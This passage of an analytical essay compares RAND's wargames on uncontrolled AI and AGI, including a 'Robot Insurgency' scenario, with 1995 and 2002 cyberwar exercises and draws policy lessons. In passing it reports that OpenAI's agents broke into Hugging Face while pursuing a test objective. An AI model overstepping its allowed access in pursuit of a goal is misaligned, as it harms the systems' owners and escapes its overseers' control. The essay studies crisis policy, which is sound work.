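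Familiar ideas worked less well when the attacker was an AI that didn't communicate and had no known motive. The players didn't know what it valued, so they had nothing to threaten. They asked for an analysis of its psychology and for new rules of engagement, which tell forces when and how they may fight. This supports the view that existing theory doesn't fully cover uncontrolled AI. The players' choice to start with familiar ideas is only weak evidence that those ideas are right. The players had been chosen for their experience of government, played government roles and considered options from an imaginary staff, so they were likely to start with those ideas anyway.

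The real break-in at Hugging Face was easier to understand than what RAND's players faced, because OpenAI's agents were pursuing the objective of a test. The public learned this from OpenAI, which fits the European finding that governments depend on developers for information. If a developer's agents carried out an attack and the developer stayed silent, the situation would be closer to RAND's scenario.

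The 1995 exercises show that an appealing analogy can be hard to apply. RAND proposed a "minimum essential information infrastructure" to keep the country running during a cyberattack. The idea came from the emergency network for sending nuclear orders. Players found it very attractive but weren't sure how to achieve it. The nuclear network serves a few users with one urgent purpose, whereas a national economy depends on thousands of companies that disagree about what is essential and who should pay.

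From those exercises, Molander and colleagues concluded that key assumptions of American military strategy were "obsolescent and inadequate" for the new threat. Seven years later, the US Naval War College and the consultancy Gartner had specialists in telecommunications, the internet, electricity and finance spend three days planning a "Digital Pearl Harbor". The outcome fell well short of the mass devastation that officials had predicted, according to The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* (2002). The 1995 verdict is therefore a reason for caution about treating the AGI exercises as proof that strategy needs replacing, though the more specific warnings from that year have held up better. Governments still find it hard to tell an attack from an accident, and distance still doesn't protect American networks.

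Players' advice on shutting down infrastructure has reversed. The 1995 players broadly agreed that a shutdown would be no defence, and some doubted it was possible. Thirty years later, every Robot Insurgency group wanted to shut something down, probably because the attackers in that scenario had turned vehicles and robots into weapons, so switching them off would stop the attack as well as the service.

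None of RAND's published exercises tests the conference panel's expectation of gradual change. They take place within 18 months, leave most of the world as it is and begin with a shock, because RAND expects governments to make AI policy mainly in response to crises. A fairer test might let a rival improve its forces over ten years, with each turn covering one annual budget. The players would have to decide when to stop buying ships that AI might soon make easy to find, without a sudden shock to prompt the decision.
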